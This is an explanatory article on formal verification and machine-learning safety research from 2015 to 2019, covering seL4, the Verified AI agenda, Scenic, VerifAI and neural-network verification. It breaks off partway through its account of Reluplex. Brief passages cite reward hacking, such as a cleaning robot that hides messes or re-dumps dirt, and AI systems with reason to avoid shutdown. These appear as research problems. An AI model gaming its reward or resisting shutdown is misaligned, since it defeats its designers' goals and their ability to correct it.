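# The Verified AI Agenda and Machine Learning Safety, 2016 to 2019

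## What is formal verification, and what were the two safety agendas?

Verified artificial intelligence, or Verified AI, is the goal of building AI systems with strong assurance, ideally a mathematical proof, that they meet precisely stated requirements. Two safety programs appeared within days of each other in the summer of 2016. Three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set out one for Verified AI, and a group of machine learning researchers, most of them at Google and OpenAI, published one for preventing accidents in systems that learn. The second program relied mainly on better objectives, training and human oversight, and only a little on proof. Both groups were worried about cars, robots and software that learn their behavior from data instead of following a programmer's instructions, but they mostly worked separately over the next three years.

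The Berkeley program grew out of formal methods, the field that specifies, designs and checks systems by mathematical proof and automated search.

### A proof about a braking car

Formal verification means checking whether a system, in a modeled environment, satisfies a mathematically stated property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a program, the verifier, that takes three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the required property Φ. The verifier returns YES if S satisfies Φ in E and NO if it does not. With a NO, it typically also returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ.

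A driver-assistance controller with no learning in it gives a concrete example of S, E and Φ. The controller, from *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), must stop a car at or before a stop sign. Let p be the car's position, v its speed, B the deceleration its brakes deliver, and m the position of the sign. Φ is p ≤ m. E is the physics, in which position changes at rate v, speed changes at the acceleration the controller has chosen, and braking cannot push the car backward. S is the controller's rule. A braking car needs a distance of v²/2B to stop, so the controller may accelerate only while p + v²/2B < m. Otherwise it must brake, or stay put if the car is already standing. For a car moving at 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second every second, the stopping distance is 40 meters.

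The proof tracks q = p + v²/2B, the point where the car would come to rest if it braked now. While the car brakes, q stays constant because the remaining stopping distance shrinks as fast as the car moves forward. While the car accelerates, q moves toward the sign, but the controller must brake as soon as q reaches m, so q never passes m. The car is never ahead of its own stopping point, so p never passes m either. Formal methods researchers call a condition like q ≤ m an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and no step of the system can make it false. The proof covers every speed, every safe starting position and every sequence of choices by the controller, while test driving could cover only some of them.

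If the engineer had instead written "brake 30 meters before the sign," the verifier would return NO. One counterexample would be a car that arrives at 20 meters per second and stops 10 meters too late.

The answer depends on E as much as on S. The model above lets the controller react at the exact instant q reaches m. A controller that checks every 50 milliseconds can let the car travel another meter at that speed before the next check, so the rule needs more margin. Moving obstacles also require more margin. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) considers a robot that moves at speed v and brakes at rate b among obstacles moving at up to speed V. The robot has to keep a distance greater than v²/2b + V·v/b, where the second term is the distance an obstacle can cover while the robot is stopping. If the robot moves at 2 meters per second and brakes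 at 2 meters per second squared, an obstacle approaching at 1 meter per second doubles the required gap from one meter to two. A rule proved safe only for stationary obstacles could therefore let the robot hit a pedestrian.

A verifier is *sound* if it never calls a false property true. It is *complete* if it always finds a proof or a counterexample in a finite amount of time, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines the term for neural networks. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Researchers give up completeness mostly for speed. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a fast method may compute a range of outputs wider than the true one. If a network's output never exceeds 0.9 and the limit is 1, a method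 that can only bound the output by 1.2 will fail to confirm that the network stays within the limit. Verification of systems that combine software with physical motion cannot be fully automated, because the general problem is undecidable. A human therefore has to guide KeYmaera, the prover that Quesel and colleagues use, where its automatic search fails.

Soundness is also a claim about the model, which can differ from the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a way to exploit the gap between a network's full-precision model and the network as deployed, which could mislead every sound verifier the researchers knew of.

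### Where proofs had worked by 2016

Formal verification became routine in chip design. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) trace Intel's focus on verified arithmetic to the discovery in 1994 of a bug in the Pentium processor's division circuit. Testing cannot cover such circuits, because a single instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009), Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues at Intel reported going further than anyone at the company had before. For the part of the Core i7 that carries out the computations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, they made proof the main check and dropped coverage-driven testing, the usual method. The work took about twenty person-years, roughly what testing would have required. Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, the lowest number for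 any major component of the design.

The best-known software case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. A microkernel runs with full privileges, so any bug in it can do arbitrary damage. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's C code always follows a written specification of what the kernel should do. Their paper, *seL4*, illustrates the advantage over testing with a line of code that computes x/y if x is less than y, and y/x otherwise. Tests with x = 4, y = 2 and x = 8, y = 16 execute every part of that line without trouble, but the inputs x = 0, y = −1 make it divide by zero.

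The kernel has 8,700 lines of C. Specifying, designing and writing it took about 30 person-months. The proof took about 20 person-years, though nearly half of that went into general tools that others could reuse. Testing and early use revealed 16 bugs in the C code, and verification revealed another 144, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. Klein's team writes that formal verification "can never be absolute," and its proof assumes that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and boot code are correct.

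Intel's engineers and the seL4 team each started from a complete design that people had written, and could say what every piece was for.

### Why a trained network is different

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by coefficients called weights, adds the products together with an offset, and passes each sum through a simple function. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 3 and 2, weights 1 and −2, and no offset, the sum is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0. Liu and colleagues write layer i as z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), where W_i holds the weights, b_i holds the offsets, and σ is the simple function. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds a score for each possible label.

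The engineer who wrote the stop-sign rule included v²/2B because she knew some physics. Nobody writes a network's weights that way. People choose the layout of the layers, a collection of examples, and a measure of error. A training program then runs the network on the examples, calculates how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many such steps, the weights usually settle at values that make the network work.

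A finished network is as exact as a C program in the sense that its weights determine everything it computes, and a verifier can take them as part of S. But the seL4 team could also compare the kernel's code with a description of its intended behavior, down to how the scheduler picks the next task. No such description exists for an individual weight in the middle of a network, because nobody decided what that weight should do.

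The whole network is also hard to specify. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a module in a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. Its specification would have to define which arrays of pixel values show a human being, and engineers turn to learning precisely because they cannot write that definition down. Narrower properties are easier to state, such as the requirement that every image within a distance ε of a given photograph gets the same label as the photograph. Liu and colleagues write such requirements in the form "if the input is in set X, the output is in set Y," and survey the algorithms that check them over all of X. Proving the same-label requirement is useful because sampling can never cover all the inputs, but a network that gave the photograph and every image near it the same wrong label would also satisfy it.

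### The research priorities of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter that eventually collected more than 8,000 signatures. Its companion text, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), describes the research the letter called for and combines proof and the broader worries about AI in a single program. The text also appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015. Stuart Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

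"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divides the technical work on robust AI by the way a system can fail. Verification addresses the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity addresses "Did I build the right system?" Security covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders. Control covers what people can still do when a running system turns out to be wrong, for instance how a self-driving car returns control to its driver.

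In their account, a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." (Their lower-case φ belongs with E in the Berkeley scheme, and their ψ corresponds to Φ.) For the stop-sign controller, φ includes the assumption that the brakes deliver B, and ψ requires that the car not pass the sign.

A system with a flawless proof can still do harm if φ is false. On a wet road that halves the braking, the theorem no longer applies, and the car needs 80 meters to stop from 20 meters per second. The system can also do harm if ψ is not what people wanted. A car that never moves satisfies p ≤ m. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor. At Intel, one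 of the three bugs that escaped Kaivola and colleagues got through because the specification treated a condition that mattered as irrelevant. In another, the circuit correctly implemented a protocol with its neighbor, but the protocol was wrong.

No proof can close this gap completely. Proving that satisfying ψ leads to good outcomes would require a formal definition of "good," and Russell and colleagues point out that none exists independently of the specification. They add that in ordinary software, too, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

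The agenda acknowledged that systems that learn are hard to verify. Traditional software runs on a known machine, whereas a robot acts in a world its designers know only partly. One way around this is to prove only that the system acts correctly given what it knows. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees, but mostly under unrealistic conditions, and even then they require prohibitively large samples. The agenda treated modular designs as more promising, because guarantees about components can be combined into guarantees about the whole. For the long term, it applied the same four headings to more capable systems. Under verification it raised the problem of systems that modify themselves, where Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to the obvious approach, and under control the problem of systems that have reason to avoid being shut down.

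### The two agendas of June 2016

The machine learning researchers published first. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. They wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once, and they said that nobody needed to invoke superintelligent machines to take such problems seriously. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented the same list to a wider public on Google's research blog. The running example is an office cleaning robot that learns by trial and error from a reward, a score that training pushes it to raise:

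- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that gets the cleaning done faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: it should not earn its reward by covering a mess with something its camera cannot see through.
- Scalable oversight: it should learn to bin candy wrappers and set aside a stray phone without asking a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
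- Robustness to distributional shift: methods it learned on a factory floor should not cause damage in an office.

The first two come from a wrong objective, the third from an objective that is impractical to check often, and the last two from the learning process. Much of this falls under validity in the 2015 priorities, a document that Amodei and colleagues cited. They also praised the formal verification of the federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but noted that such work had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible."

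Seshia and colleagues explained why each of the three inputs to the verification question is hard to supply when a system learns, using self-driving cars as their main example. For a car in rush-hour traffic, an engineer may not even be able to list the features of the environment that E should contain. They named five challenges, from modeling the environment to making verifiers fast enough, and paired each with a principle for meeting it. They proposed leaving the learned component without an exact specification and writing one for the whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object while in motion. This proposal shaped much of the later work. The distance requirement does not refer to pixels, and it closely resembles requirements that researchers had already proved for robots without learned parts.

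### Timeline, 2015 to 2019

- **January 11, 2015.** Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announces the letter on the Future of Life Institute's website. The accompanying research priorities reach their January version on the 23rd.
- **December 2015.** *AI Magazine* prints the letter, by Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It names formal methods among the fields that the work needs.
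- **June 22, 2016.** Google's research blog announces "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."
- **Late June 2016.** "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" appears; an early version carries the date July 1.
- **2017.** Guy Katz and colleagues publish Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks that use ReLUs.
- **August 16, 2017.** DARPA (2017), the research agency of the US Defense Department, announces Assured Autonomy, a program on safety guarantees for vehicles, aircraft and other physical systems that learn.
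- **March 2019.** Liu and colleagues post the first version of their survey of methods for verifying neural networks.

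## What did the 2016 Verified AI paper propose, and how was it carried out?

"Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" is a research plan, in which Seshia and colleagues listed five challenges and principles. It contains no new verifier or theorem, but the Berkeley group spent the next several years building tools that followed the plan. Most of these tools search for failures and cannot prove that none exist.

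### Five challenges and five principles

Engineers verifying a device driver know exactly which signals pass between it and the rest of the computer. If they are unsure how the rest of the computer will behave, they let their model of it, E, do more than the real machine could, because a proof that covers extra behaviors also covers the real ones. This approach fails for a car on a city street. If E allows every other driver to swerve at any moment, even a well-designed car can crash in the model, and the verifier returns counterexamples too unrealistic for engineers to act on.

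Seshia and colleagues proposed introspective environment modeling, which starts from the car itself. An algorithm analyzes the system S and extracts assumptions A about the environment that are sufficient to guarantee Φ. The car then monitors A while it drives. For example, the car with the stop-sign controller could measure its own deceleration, detect on a wet road that the brakes no longer deliver B, and drive more slowly from then on. The weaker A is, the more often it holds, but A also has to be easy to monitor and, if there is a person at the wheel, simple enough to explain. The researchers accepted that they might therefore need a stronger A than the proof requires. By 2017 they could extract such assumptions in simple cases. They wanted to learn models of human drivers from data, and had already run experiments with people in driving simulators.

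Their principle for specification was to write Φ for the whole car. An engineer who wants to test the neural network alone still needs some standard for its outputs. The researchers thought an approximate standard would be enough, and that an algorithm could infer it from examples of the network's behavior. They also noted that formal methods researchers usually write requirements that a run either meets or fails, whereas machine learning researchers write a numerical reward or cost to maximize or minimize. A logic that returns a number could serve both groups.

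Modeling S is hard because a network has thousands of parameters or more, and some systems keep learning after delivery, so a proof about the network may no longer hold once it changes. Seshia and colleagues suggested replacing the network in the model with an abstraction, a much simpler version that keeps only what matters for Φ. If a learned component reports how uncertain its output is, they said, the model of the rest of the system should include that uncertainty. They also hoped for components that explain their predictions and methods that trace a system failure to the part responsible.

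Learned components also need data, both for training and for testing, and the data have to be realistic and varied at once. The candidate here was control improvisation, a problem that researchers had first defined for generating jazz melodies over a given harmony. *Control Improvisation* (2014) gave the problem a general theory and suggested other uses, such as switching the lights in a house on and off the way its occupants would. An improviser is a program that draws random examples under three conditions, which *Control Improvisation* (2017) states as probabilities:

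- Hard constraint: every example it draws is legal, with probability 1.
- Soft constraint: with probability at least 1 − ε, the example also has some further desired property, such as resembling real traffic.
- Randomness: each legal example comes up with a probability between a chosen floor and a chosen ceiling.

The conditions can conflict. Suppose there are 100 legal traffic scenes, ε is 0.1, and no scene may come up more than 2 percent of the time. If 60 of the scenes are realistic, an improviser can draw each of those with probability 1.5 percent and each of the others with probability 0.25 percent. Realistic scenes then make up 90 percent of the draws, exactly the minimum the soft constraint allows. If only 40 are realistic, they can make up at most 80 percent of the draws, so no improviser exists. The engineer then has to accept less realism or more repetition.

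The last challenge was scale. Because the general verification problem is undecidable, the researchers saw two options: find narrower but still realistic problems, or accept methods that are incomplete or unsound. They favored treating verification as optimization, in which a program searches for the run that comes closest to violating Φ. Car makers already used such searches on conventional software.

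### How the paper changed between 2016 and 2022

The Berkeley researchers wrote the first version for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University and published a substantially different one in October 2017. They merged data generation and scalability into a single challenge about "computational engines" for training, testing and verification, and added a new challenge, correct-by-construction design, which means building a system so that it meets Φ from the start. One way to do this pairs a learning program with a falsifier, which searches for counterexamples, or inputs on which the learned component breaks its specification. When the falsifier finds one, the learning program corrects the component and the falsifier searches again.

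Seshia and colleagues called this perhaps the toughest of the five challenges. They thought it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to build many systems this way, such as self-driving cars. For those they recommended combining checks at design time with monitoring and recovery on the road. In an older technique called Simplex, a simple controller with a safety proof can take over from a complicated one without a proof.

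The goal also softened. In 2016 it was to design AI systems that are "provably correct." In the introduction of the 2017 version, this became "strong, ideally provable, assurances," although the abstract still has the old phrase. The 2017 version also uses "formal verification" for any technique with some element of formal methods. This includes simulations that look for violations of a formal specification by best-effort search, so a tool can count as verification without proving anything.

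A further revision followed in 2020, and in July 2022 *Communications of the ACM* published a longer version, *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*. It keeps the five challenge areas of 2017 but offers three principles for each. It puts more weight on searching over meaningful features of a scene, such as the color of a car or the time of day, than over individual pixels. Seshia and his co-authors also concede that some environments will always lie outside any guarantee, which makes recovery at run time essential.

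### How a requirement becomes a number

The group applied these principles to a car that brakes for obstacles and must always stay more than 2 meters from them. In signal temporal logic (STL), this requirement is written G(dist > 2), where dist is a signal, a quantity that varies over time, and G stands for "globally," meaning at every moment of the run. STL also has an operator F, for "eventually," so F(speed < 1) requires the speed to fall below 1 at some moment. An engineer can restrict either operator to a time window, such as the first ten seconds.

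STL also assigns each run a robustness value, which measures how far the run is from violating the requirement, or from satisfying it. At a single moment, the value of dist > 2 is the margin dist − 2. For G, the value is the smallest of these margins over the run. Suppose a simulator records distances of 12, 7, 3 and 1.5 meters as the car brakes. The margins are 10, 5, 1 and −0.5, so the robustness of the run is −0.5. The negative sign means that the car violated the requirement, here by half a meter. If the car had stopped at 2.5 meters, the value would have been 0.5 and the run would have passed.

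Longer formulas follow similar rules. F takes the largest margin over time, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. However long the formula, each run ends up with one number. (The number can mix units. In a formula that limits both distance and speed, half a meter counts the same as half a meter per second unless the engineer rescales one of them.)

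In slides from 2021, Seshia presents this as the step that turns verification into an optimization problem. A falsifier runs the simulation, reads the robustness value, and changes the starting conditions to try to bring the value below zero. If a start at 15 meters per second gives a value of 3 and a start at 16 gives 1.8, it makes sense to try 17 next. If the requirement were only true or false, both runs would pass, and the results would give no hint about where to look next.

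### Which misclassifications cause a crash

When a neural network detects the obstacles, the search has to cover every picture the camera might take, as well as speeds and distances. A color picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible values. Searching only for misclassified pictures is easier, but many of them would never cause an accident. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) found a way to split the search and keep only the misclassifications that could cause one.

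The car from the stop-sign example, whose brakes slow it by 5 meters per second every second, illustrates the idea. Suppose another car is standing 40 meters ahead. A camera and a neural network can detect it at that distance, while a radar detects it only at 30 meters. The only requirement is that the two cars do not touch.

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | If the network detects the obstacle at 40 m | If only the radar detects it, at 30 m |
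| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 22.5 | stops | stops |
| 18 | 32.4 | stops | crashes |
| 25 | 62.5 | crashes | crashes |

At 15 meters per second the radar is enough to prevent a crash, and at 25 even a perfect network could not prevent one. The network's output affects the outcome only between about 17 and 20 meters per second, so only those speeds require examining pictures.

The full method works this out by simulation:

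1. Replace the network with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car stays safe. Any crash that remains comes from the brakes or the controller, and the method reports it as a counterexample.
2. Replace the network with one that is always wrong, and find the starting conditions from which the car is still safe.
3. Take the conditions that were safe in step 1 but not in step 2. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia call these the region of uncertainty.
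4. Search for pictures that the real network misclassifies, but only pictures that fit conditions in this region.
5. Put the real network back, run the whole simulation with those pictures, and compute the robustness value. A negative value confirms that the misclassification leads to a violation.

If step 5 turns up no violation, the method revises the region and goes back to step 4.

Step 4 still involves far too many pictures, so the researchers described each one by three numbers between 0 and 1: the obstacle's sideways position, its distance, and the brightness of the image. A program pastes a car onto a photograph of a desert road to match these numbers. It picks the numbers from sequences that spread evenly across the possible combinations, since random points tend to leave gaps. Testing a network on the pictures produces a map of where it fails. The researchers made maps for AlexNet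 and Inception-v3, two widely used image classifiers, with 1,000 pictures each. AlexNet did worse, and mostly failed when the car was in the middle of the road rather than in one of the two lanes. It may have had too few training pictures of that kind.

They then connected AlexNet to a simulated emergency brake with a 30-meter radar, and considered starting speeds of up to 40 miles per hour and distances of up to 60 meters. They chose a picture from the map that AlexNet misclassifies, a dark one with the obstacle in the middle of the road. Starting at 25 miles per hour and 40 meters gave a robustness value of −24.60, a violation. Starting at 27 miles per hour and 45 meters gave −23.86, and starting at 31 miles per hour and 56 meters gave −24.38. Three other candidates were harmless, including 28 miles per hour at 50 meters, which had a value of 9.93.

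The most convincing test changed only the picture and kept the speed and distance fixed. When the obstacle was moved to the side of the road, where AlexNet recognizes it, the value for a start at 27 miles per hour went from −23.86 to 9.09, and the value for a start at 31 went from −24.38 to 12.41, so the misclassification caused the crash. Inception-v3, by contrast, failed on one isolated picture in the middle of a group it classified correctly, but that picture showed a car 4.88 meters away, well within range of the radar. A simulation with a perfect classifier would have crashed from the same speeds.

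These are individual cases, and the experiments include no failure rate or comparison with plain random search. A person also chose which pictures to try by looking at the map, and defined how a position in the picture corresponds to a distance on the road.

The longer journal version of the paper adds a second car, which brakes for cows in a simulator from the online school Udacity. The car's network classified 95 percent of the validation pictures correctly. The researchers varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of misclassified pictures. Most of those they tried in the simulator made the car hit the cow. For this car, they searched the complete system directly, without using the perfect and always-wrong classifiers.

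A real network may also behave unlike either imaginary classifier, detecting an obstacle in one frame and missing it in the next. The car could then brake, speed up and brake again, and crash from a starting condition that was safe in both simulations. The region of uncertainty is a good place to look first, but starting conditions outside it are not necessarily safe.

### Scenic, a language for describing the environment

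Three numbers can describe one car on one desert road, but real traffic takes more. Placing cars at random does not work, because if a program scatters twelve cars over a map, some will face sideways and others will occupy the same spot. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018), presented at a programming languages conference in 2019, introduced a programming language for describing which scenes make sense.

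A Scenic program uses a map and a library of object types to describe the objects in a scene in phrases close to English. One line can put a car 20 to 40 meters ahead of the camera and up to 10 meters to either side, facing within 5 degrees of the road's direction. Each run produces a different scene, with a specific position, heading, model and color for every car, and a simulator renders it as an image. The program therefore defines a probability distribution over environments, so it can serve as the environment model E for a street where nobody can list every possibility.

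Scenic is also a practical form of control improvisation. It draws scenes at random and discards those that break a requirement. By default, it rejects scenes in which objects overlap, leave the map or are invisible from the camera, and users can add further hard requirements. They can also add soft requirements, each with a probability. If the probability is 0.9, Scenic enforces the condition in a random 90 percent of its attempts, so the condition holds in at least 90 percent of the scenes. For the scenarios the researchers tried, Scenic needed at most several hundred attempts and a few seconds per scene.

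The Scenic case study tested squeezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars, on pictures from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. It measured precision, the share of the network's boxes that match a car, and recall, the share of cars that the network finds. After training on 4,000 general scenes from Scenic, the network had a precision of 85.7 percent at noon in sunshine and 72.8 percent at midnight in rain. Recall hardly changed, so darkness and rain mainly led to more false or badly placed boxes.

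Next they worked on cars that partly hide one another. They trained the network on 5,000 pictures that other researchers had collected by letting the game's own drivers roam. Its precision on overlapping cars was 62.8 percent. When they replaced 250 of the pictures with Scenic pictures of overlapping cars, that precision rose to 68.9 percent, and precision on the original kind of picture stayed at about 73 percent. These figures are averages over eight training runs, whose results differed by several points.

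Scenic also helped to explain one of the network's failures, in which it had reported three cars in a picture that contained one. The researchers wrote variations of the scene that changed one feature at a time and generated 150 pictures from each. Changing the background hardly helped, with a precision of 50.5 percent, while changing the car's model and color raised precision to 80.3 percent. Further variations suggested that the car's closeness to the camera contributed to the error. Replacing a tenth of the original training set with pictures of close cars raised precision on general scenes from 82.9 to 87.4 percent and lowered recall by about one point. Training on cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed picture, a standard remedy, lowered precision to 78.7 percent. All the test pictures came from the same game, so the study does not show how much the network would improve on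 a real street.

### VerifAI and the search for failures

Scenic describes the environment, E. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced VerifAI, open-source software that combines this description with the system, S, and the requirement, Φ. The user supplies a system that can run in a simulator, an environment, usually written as a Scenic program, and a requirement, which can be written in a temporal logic similar to STL, for instance. VerifAI chooses a scene, runs it in the simulator, and computes the robustness value. Some of its search methods use earlier values to decide what to try next, while others sample without feedback. VerifAI returns the runs that violate the requirement and collects them in a table, which engineers can search for patterns or use to generate new training data.

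VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, so it works with the many simulators that companies already have. But this means its only information about the system is how the runs turn out, and it cannot analyze runs it has not tried.

In one demonstration, a simulated car had to drive around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes 15 meters from them. VerifAI varied positions, speeds, reaction times and the color of the broken-down vehicle, and found that the network misses the cones when the vehicle behind them is orange. The car then changed lanes too late and crashed. Testing the network alone would have shown that it misses cones against an orange background, but not that this error was enough to cause a crash.

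In another experiment, the researchers trained a network over 100,000 episodes to balance a pole on a moving cart. They then varied the starting position and angle, and the pole's length and mass. The controller had looked reliable, but it failed in 38 of 1,000 simulated trials. The Berkeley group later used the same tools on an aircraft taxiing system.

### A test on a real car

All of this happened in simulators. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether the failures also occur in the real world. They worked with the American Automobile Association and LG Electronics, and ran Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software, on a Lincoln sedan at a test site in Concord, California. LG's engineers built a detailed copy of the site for the simulator.

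The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated, and walked on. The Scenic program left open when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The requirement was G(dist > 2.5), meaning that the distance must always exceed 2.5 meters. Even this simple formula took some judgment to write, because the simulator measured distance between the centers of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 meters from its center, but its side is only 0.95 meters away, so a pedestrian approaching from the side could break the requirement without a near miss.

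VerifAI ran 1,294 simulated tests, and about 2 percent violated the requirement. The violations followed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed. The researchers repeated seven of the tests on the track with a pedestrian dummy, for 23 runs in total. Two of the seven had failed in simulation, and 5 of their 8 track runs violated the requirement, including one collision. The other five had passed in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe.

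So the simulator was a good guide to which tests were worth running on the track. This matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment there and another half day for about 25 runs. The simulator was much less reliable for predicting distances. One test kept the pedestrian at least 5.85 meters away in simulation, but the first run on the track came within 1.94 meters. Over five runs of another test, the closest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 meters.

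The researchers also fed the conditions of four real runs back into the simulator and compared the simulated paths with the real ones. They used the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation between two paths in space or time. If the value were small enough, engineers could transfer a guarantee from simulation to reality, but the values were between 5 and 11 meters or seconds, far too large for that.

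The collision happened because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. But the researchers attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to perception. They attributed another to Apollo's wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and the other four to its planning, which switched back and forth between yielding and going first. This is good evidence for specifying the whole car, since a perfect pedestrian detector would not have prevented most of these failures.

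### What a search cannot establish

A falsifier's failure to find errors does not prove that the system is safe. If all 1,294 tests had passed, and they were independent random draws, the results would rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 430 with 95 percent confidence. That is a weak guarantee for a maneuver that cars perform millions of times a day, and it would hold only for this intersection, this pedestrian and this simulator. The calculation also does not apply when a falsifier chooses tests based on earlier results, because those tests are not independent.

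Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia described how their method could lead to a proof. An engineer would need a verifier that can prove the car safe with the two imaginary classifiers, and a systematic way to cover the entire region of uncertainty. They left both to future work. (Other researchers tried to prove properties of the network itself.)

The approach also depends on having a requirement for the whole system that is easy to write. A car can be required to avoid collisions, which a simulator can detect from positions. Seshia and colleagues expected systems to have such a requirement "in many if not most cases." The approach helps much less with a program that holds a conversation, because the program's entire output is language, and whether an answer is misleading is as hard to define for the whole program as for the network inside it.

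Driving has more than one requirement, and the requirements can conflict. For example, a car may have to cross a lane marking to avoid a cyclist. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem, with driving scenarios written in Scenic and several objectives that a car has to satisfy together.

### The tools in 2025 and 2026

*Scenic* (2020), an extended description of the Scenic language, covers combining simple scenarios into complex ones. The language is now commonly used to test self-driving software. *AutonomyLens* (2026) counts it among the de facto standards for structured environments, along with the CARLA driving simulator and OpenSCENARIO, an industry format. It finds much less support for drones and ships, which must deal with wind, currents and the loss of satellite navigation.

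The main change is that software now writes the scenarios. *AutonomyLens* uses a language model to write, run and analyze them. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses language models to write test scenarios for self-driving cars in an expanded version of Scenic, and *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares large and small language models at writing Scenic programs for CARLA. *ScenicRules* uses a conventional program, not a language model, to assemble the code for its common scenarios from a list of maneuvers and positions. Automation makes it easy to produce many environments, but someone still has to check that each one describes the intended traffic. This is easier with a short Scenic program than with a folder of generated pictures.

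Researchers are still studying the difference between simulation and reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), published six years after the tests in Concord, surveys the problem, including attempts to measure the gap for cameras, vehicle motion and whole simulators.

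## Could a trained neural network be proved to meet a specification?

By 2017, researchers could prove that small networks met some requirements. The Berkeley falsifiers test a system as a black box, one run at a time. A neural network verifier instead uses the network's weights to check a whole range of inputs at once. Most of the difficulty comes from one simple operation inside the network.

### Why ReLU units make proof hard

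That operation is the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. The unit is active if z is positive and inactive if z is negative.

Without ReLUs, a network would be a list of linear equations. Linear programming could then quickly determine whether any input violates a linear requirement, since it either finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities or shows that none exist. ReLUs prevent this because their graph has a kink at zero.

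Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each take any value from 0 to 1. Its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

and the requirement is y ≤ 1.5.

Interval bounds take the least computation of any way to attempt a proof. They give each quantity a range based on the ranges of the quantities before it. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too weak to prove that y ≤ 1.5. An output of 2 is impossible, since it would require x₁ to exceed x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeds x₁ by 1. Interval bounds don't rule it out because they don't account for both units depending on the same inputs.

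Splitting the problem by which unit is active gives a better answer:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₂ ≥ x₁, the first unit outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls under one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds.

Two units have four combinations of active and inactive states. Here the other two combinations arise only when x₁ = x₂, and then y is 0. A network with n units has up to 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Linear programming can check each one, but a practical verifier has to rule out almost all of them without checking them individually.

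### How Reluplex searches

Earlier verifiers for neural networks could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden units, the units between the inputs and the outputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that worked on networks with 300. The name combines "ReLU" with "simplex," an algorithm for linear programming.

Reluplex looks for a violation. For the network above, it would search for an input that makes y at least 1.5, and if there is none, the requirement holds. The search works as follows:

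1. Give each ReLU two variables, z for the sum that goes in and a for the output. All the other constraints are linear. In the example they are z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = x₂ − x₁ and y = a₁ + a₂, along with the limits on the inputs and on y.
2. Use simplex to satisfy the linear constraints. For the moment, let a differ from max(0, z).
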